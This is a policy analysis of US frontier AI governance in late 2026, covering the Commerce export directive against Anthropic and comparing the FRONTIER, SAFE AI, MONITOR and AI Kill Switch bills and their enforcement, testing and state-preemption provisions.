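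Any particular use of the power can begin and end quickly. Lutnick's letter took two models offline in an evening, and another letter ended the restriction 18 days later. He or a successor could reimpose it just as fast, or never do so. Anthropic's commitments are no more secure, since they are promises to a cabinet secretary and the government has not published their detailed terms.

The voluntary review that Trump had announced ten days earlier happens before a model is released and cannot block the release. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release and backed his demand with criminal penalties. The company had already let the government test the model.

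Kessler told the House committee that any company tempted to skip the voluntary review now knows the bureau can restrict who gets its models. That threat gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but Anthropic had cooperated before the release and received the letter anyway, so companies have less reason to think that volunteering will protect them.

According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler also called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government. The August framework is still secret, so developers cannot look up what would prompt another letter.

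Even on Commerce's broad reading, export law did not let Lutnick forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens. They lost access to Fable only because the company could not tell them apart from other users. A developer that verified its users' nationality could keep a restricted model running in the United States. The regulations also exempt technology and software that a developer has already published, so a similar letter would do little to restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

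## The argument that frontier AI oversight needs a statute, and the bills before Congress

Neither Trump's voluntary review of frontier models nor Lutnick's directive to Anthropic rested on a law that Congress wrote for AI. Members of both parties want such a law, and by early December 2026 they had published several competing proposals, none of which Congress had passed.

The case for a statute combines several claims that are easy to mistake for one. For example, someone can accept that executive orders are fragile and still think the statute Congress is likely to pass would be worse.

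### Reversible orders and slow statutes

A safeguard that exists only by executive order lasts only until a president revokes it. In September 2026, more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for standards that the government sets and enforces. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they credited developers with progress on voluntary agreements but objected that these cover only what the companies allow. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, had similarly complained that the June order created the framework for a workable regime without making it mandatory.

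These critics mostly object that the current arrangements are voluntary, which is a different weakness from being reversible. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory although it came from an order, and the 2020 act behind NIST's AI work created voluntary standards. Reversibility is a stronger objection to orders on AI than to orders in general, because presidents have left most past orders in place but the 2023 AI order was revoked after 448 days.

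The best reply to the argument for a statute is that executive orders can be issued and corrected quickly. Lutnick withdrew his licence requirement after 18 days, whereas Congress has passed no general law on frontier models in the three years since Biden signed his order. If Congress does pass one, a mistake in it could remain for as long as the law is in force.

The compute threshold is the obvious candidate for such an error. Biden's figure of 10^26 operations, from October 2023, reappears in the two bills that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote together in 2026. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would then take

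4 × 10^26 ÷ 2^t

operations after t years. That falls to 10^26 after two years, and from then on a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let a regulator change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but apparently only upwards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power to "increase" them. This power would help to exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it would not let the regulator cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

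A more general solution is to put the duty in the statute and leave the technical details to people who can revise them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* praises the bill for doing this. It favors having outside assessors judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate, rather than fixing detailed technical standards in law. But the next administration can change whatever Congress leaves to officials, so this flexibility also makes the law easier to weaken.

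### What the government can already demand

No existing statute clearly lets the federal government require developers to have their models tested for safety, or block an unsafe model's release to Americans. The Defense Production Act can compel a company to hand over information, export law restricts foreigners' access, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish false promises. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, describes the result as "ad hoc governance", with the White House deciding on releases through executive orders and export directives. It calls for mandatory vetting before release, as for cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

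Trump rejects the argument that frontier AI oversight needs a statute. In a September post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The release of GPT-5.6 partly supports him. OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had since given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw this as formalising a practice of government approval for frontier models.

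OpenAI agreed to wait, but if a developer refused and offered its model only to verified Americans, officials would struggle to find a statute that let them stop it. Much of their leverage comes from the threat of another export directive, whose legality is untested. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is glad that the administration does some testing informally but wants to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward". His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

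### How courts now read agency powers

Officials could try to interpret an older law to cover AI testing or licensing, but the Supreme Court has made that harder. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They must still respect an agency's discretion, but only if they conclude that Congress granted it.

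The major questions doctrine is a further hurdle. It requires clear authorisation from Congress for policies of great economic or political importance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a law letting the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency did not allow the secretary to cancel about $430 billion of debt.

If a president told the Commerce Department to license frontier models under the Defense Production Act, a judge, who no longer has to defer to the department's reading of the law, would probably find that section 705 does not go that far. The section lets the government "obtain information", which plausibly covers a questionnaire and perhaps the results of tests a company has already run. Its wording gives much less support for ordering new tests, and less still for forbidding a release.

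The government would have a better chance in court if it could present the matter as national security. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion. A model that finds software flaws for foreign spies is more clearly a national security matter than a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But even in national security and foreign policy, the Court does not accept every broad reading of a statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the 1977 emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs.

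These doctrines also matter only if somebody sues. Anthropic had strong arguments against the June directive but chose to negotiate, so two models went offline even though the directive's legal authority was uncertain.

*Loper Bright* also strengthens the case for a statute by making a law's meaning more stable. Before that decision, the Federal Communications Commission kept changing its rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. It adopted strict rules in 2015, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, each time relying on its own reading of the same statute. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, held that the statute did not allow the strict rules, so a later commission cannot restore them simply by reinterpreting it.

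A hostile administration would find it harder to weaken an AI law through reinterpretation if the law were clearly worded. Vague wording would leave judges to decide what the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's central test is whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any powerful model.

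### Whether companies and testers will invest

People are reluctant to spend money complying with a requirement that may soon be dropped. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI diffusion rule two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so companies that prepared early may wait longer next time. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says her bill would give developers "clear rules".

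The problem is greater for the businesses that would do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private testers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. A firm that spends several years inventing them needs some assurance that developers will still have to buy its services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private testing industry makes sense while there are only about five frontier developers. The government might do the work faster and more independently, but it would need steady funding.

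However, developers have invested a good deal in oversight without being required to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives examples in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. This spring, four developers gave METR, an independent evaluator, a month of access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak, and published the result.

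Legal uncertainty has not stopped companies from building safety procedures that also serve their own interests. It more convincingly explains which safeguards they have not built. Gadinis thinks the missing safeguard is an independent check that companies followed their procedures, which costs money and can produce embarrassing results.

### A published process for stopping a model

After the June directive, Anthropic argued that the government should use its power to stop a model only through a published process. The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed proposal for one:

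1. The Commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents a present or impending catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order restricting it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
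3. Each order must explain its basis, what it restricts and what would end it. The secretary must lift it when those conditions are met or the risk has passed.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Such an order would reach further than the directive did, because it could restrict a model's development and the company's own use of it, as well as Americans' access to it. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

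The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it would leave room for restrictions made for other reasons. Lutnick's stated reason for using export law was that foreign military intelligence might obtain Anthropic's models. A later secretary could use export law again for the same stated reason and avoid both the hearing and the deadline.

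A fair process can also be so demanding that the government can hardly use it. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The burden of proof is probably a bigger problem than speed. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but it is much harder to prove that an unreleased model will imminently cause a catastrophe, particularly if the developer controls most of the evidence.

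In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made stronger proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

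### A regulator who answers to the president

Congress can create a duty, but a president can still make it ineffective by not enforcing it, cutting budgets or dismissing officials. Congress used to guard against dismissals by creating commissions whose members the president could not fire without good reason. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case that began when Trump fired a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Gadinis, the effect is that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

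In Gadinis's view, this defeats most current proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants a pause until a new cabinet department exists. Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that could block a release, and the Treasury wants an industry self-regulator that reports to one of its officials. Under each proposal, the president could fire the person ultimately in charge at will.

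Gadinis would rather copy the bodies that write accounting standards. The profession founded an international committee in London in 1973, which ran as a kind of club for 25 years. It changed because the US Securities and Exchange Commission would not otherwise recognise its rules. From 2001 the members of its standard-setting board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but have had no say in its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. An AI board on this model would write requirements for developers, and independent auditors would check compliance.

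The proposal deals well with political control of the standards but less well with enforcement. Securities law requires American companies to follow accounting standards, and Congress expressly allowed the commission to recognise a private body's rules. An AI board would need a similar law, or developers could ignore any standard they disliked. Enforcing that law would give the president's appointees a role again.

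Congress has other ways to reduce its dependence on those appointees. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss, could opt in to receive reports and seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If injured people could sue for themselves, they could enforce that liability whether or not federal officials acted, much as a rejected job applicant can under Title VII.

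### Who would benefit from a federal law

David Sacks thinks regulation would mainly benefit the companies asking for it. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

The bills' thresholds partly address this concern. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, roughly five companies meet those criteria. The duties would therefore fall on the companies Sacks suspects of seeking protection, not on start-ups. But the same few companies would supply most of the expertise on which standards are based, and would be the testers' only large customers. To monitor the second risk, the Act requires GAO to report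 each year on whether the testers remain independent of the industry.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño argues that the threat of a presidential veto could push Congress towards a light-touch law that deals with the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Supporters of state regulation fear that outcome. A weak federal law might do little harm if it left state laws in place, but one that displaced SB 53 and its counterparts could leave less oversight than exists now. The September coalition therefore asked for a federal minimum that states could build on. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

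### Five proposals compared

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026. They narrowed its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

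The same day, Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, announced the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare these three most recent proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

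| Proposal | Main duties | Who tests or audits | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | A federal or state attorney general asks a court | Bars state rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, with yearly audits | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Emergency order lasting 45 or 90 days | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
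| FRONTIER Act (revised, November) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Lighter than the July FRONTIER Act | Evaluators who need no licence | The government proves imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Get approval before release | Independent verifiers | It refuses approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
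| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Meet government safety standards, report incidents | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce secretary blocks the release | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The two bills that Obernolte and Trahan wrote together would mostly extend California's approach nationwide. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as turning leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. The draft would also let the Commerce secretary set minimum quality standards by rule, a power that California lacks.

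The July bill also narrows a gap in SB 53, whose fines do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. The July bill's "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded start-up would need only modest sales to qualify. A laboratory with no revenue would still have to submit only the basic reports.

MONITOR and SAFE AI would require more than reports and plans. Companies would need approval to release an advanced model under MONITOR, while SAFE AI would have government staff test models even before a company used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

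A testing requirement is effective only if the office that does the testing has enough money to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposal in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a proper evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. That is 120 weeks of work a year, more than two teams could complete, and developers could release the remaining models untested by CAISI.

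According to LawAI, a legal research group, the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Third Way puts the office's current budget at $15 million, above the $10 million ceiling Congress set for 2026. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no funding, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for creating the office in charge only through a line in the definitions. It is unclear how much MONITOR or SAFE AI would provide. SAFE AI would need the most money because it relies on government staff rather than verifiers hired by companies.

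**Independence.** All three December proposals would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The June draft would move CAISI out of NIST, but the secretary would appoint its director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the July bill, the secretary would also appoint the new under secretary for AI security. Trahan argues that Commerce would at least do the work in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". But the White House ended CAISI's public reports even though CAISI is part of Commerce.

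Only the July FRONTIER Act's route to court is known in detail. Lawsuits over its emergency orders would have to go to the federal district court in Washington, with appeals to the federal appeals court there. This is far more legal recourse than Anthropic had in June, when export law barred the ordinary kind of lawsuit. The June draft would involve a judge earlier. If a private verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. Because states could sue, the president could not prevent a case simply by telling the Justice Department to do nothing. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process" but do not explain in their announcement what it would involve.

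The Defense Production Act shows the risk of relying on a statute that Congress has to keep renewing. Orders under the July FRONTIER Act expire, but its summary gives no expiry date for the act itself, which is better for durability. The temporary part of the Great American AI Act is its ban on state laws about AI development, which would end after three years unless Congress extended it.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the main duties would begin in December 2028, a few weeks before the next presidential inauguration. A new president would then decide how seriously to enforce those duties before any company had got used to complying.

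The July bill's effect on California's SB 53 is harder to predict than its supporters or critics suggest. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, which could be read as sparing existing laws. But Trahan's summary says the clause is "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws. Courts would probably have to decide what "new" means. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The three December proposals avoid the question by letting stronger state laws stand, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Anthropic has called the preemption wording in its own draft "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it.

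The strongest bills would give the most discretion to officials whom the president can replace. Under MONITOR, a president could press the regulator to approve one company's model and delay a rival's, a real concern after the government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. SAFE AI's power over the pace of development could be used to prevent a disaster, to favour a company, or not at all. The July FRONTIER Act would be harder to abuse, because the secretary could act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for a limited time and subject to challenge. Those conditions would also limit the secretary's ability to act against a danger that is serious but not imminent.

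### Narrower bills

Several members have proposed smaller measures. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

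Requiring a company to be able to switch off its own servers is one of the easier ideas to turn into a lasting rule, because an outsider can check this more easily than whether a safety plan is adequate. But switching off the servers would not affect copies of a model that someone had already downloaded or stolen.

At the other extreme, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development while the government set up a new department.

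### The prospects for passage

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, a July bill with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, was still awaiting committee action (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

Every bill pending in December will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over. MONITOR was introduced a month before that date, so its text matters mainly as a starting point for next year.

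Some Democrats worried that Republicans would use the last weeks of the session to push through a bill of their choosing. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote that the bill could be one Thune was negotiating with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but that a deal was a long way off. In September, Thune had doubted whether the measure would get "any traction".

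Democrats will take control of Congress in January. That makes hearings and a vote on a strong bill more likely, but not necessarily a law. A bill would still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could then veto it. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and opposes restrictions on American developers. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. No party has held that many seats in both houses since the 1960s.

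Republicans are not united behind him. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the "hoax" description and suggested letting the industry write its own rules first, then making some of them law. House Speaker Mike Johnson would leave the rules to the industry, saying developers "can self-police". Maloy, Moran, Hawley and Obernolte have put their names to bills that go further.

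The obvious bargain would combine binding federal duties with a single national standard that replaces state AI laws. Trump asked for a national standard in 2025, and companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that overriding state laws would take a compromise between the parties, whatever the president and the courts did. Many Democrats will not trade state laws for a weak federal standard, and some conservatives reject preemption outright. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

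The December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which makes them easier for Democrats to support. It also makes Trump less likely to sign them, because overriding state laws is what he most clearly wanted from an AI law. So far SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none.

Supporters could try attaching AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 over unrelated demands, and Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his first term. The tactic works only if both parties' leaders agree to include the provision. House Republicans failed to get a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill in 2025, and a Democratic proposal for licensing would meet similar resistance. A narrower measure would have a better chance. Senior Republicans already support a kill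 switch, for example, and a House committee unanimously approved a statutory basis for CAISI.
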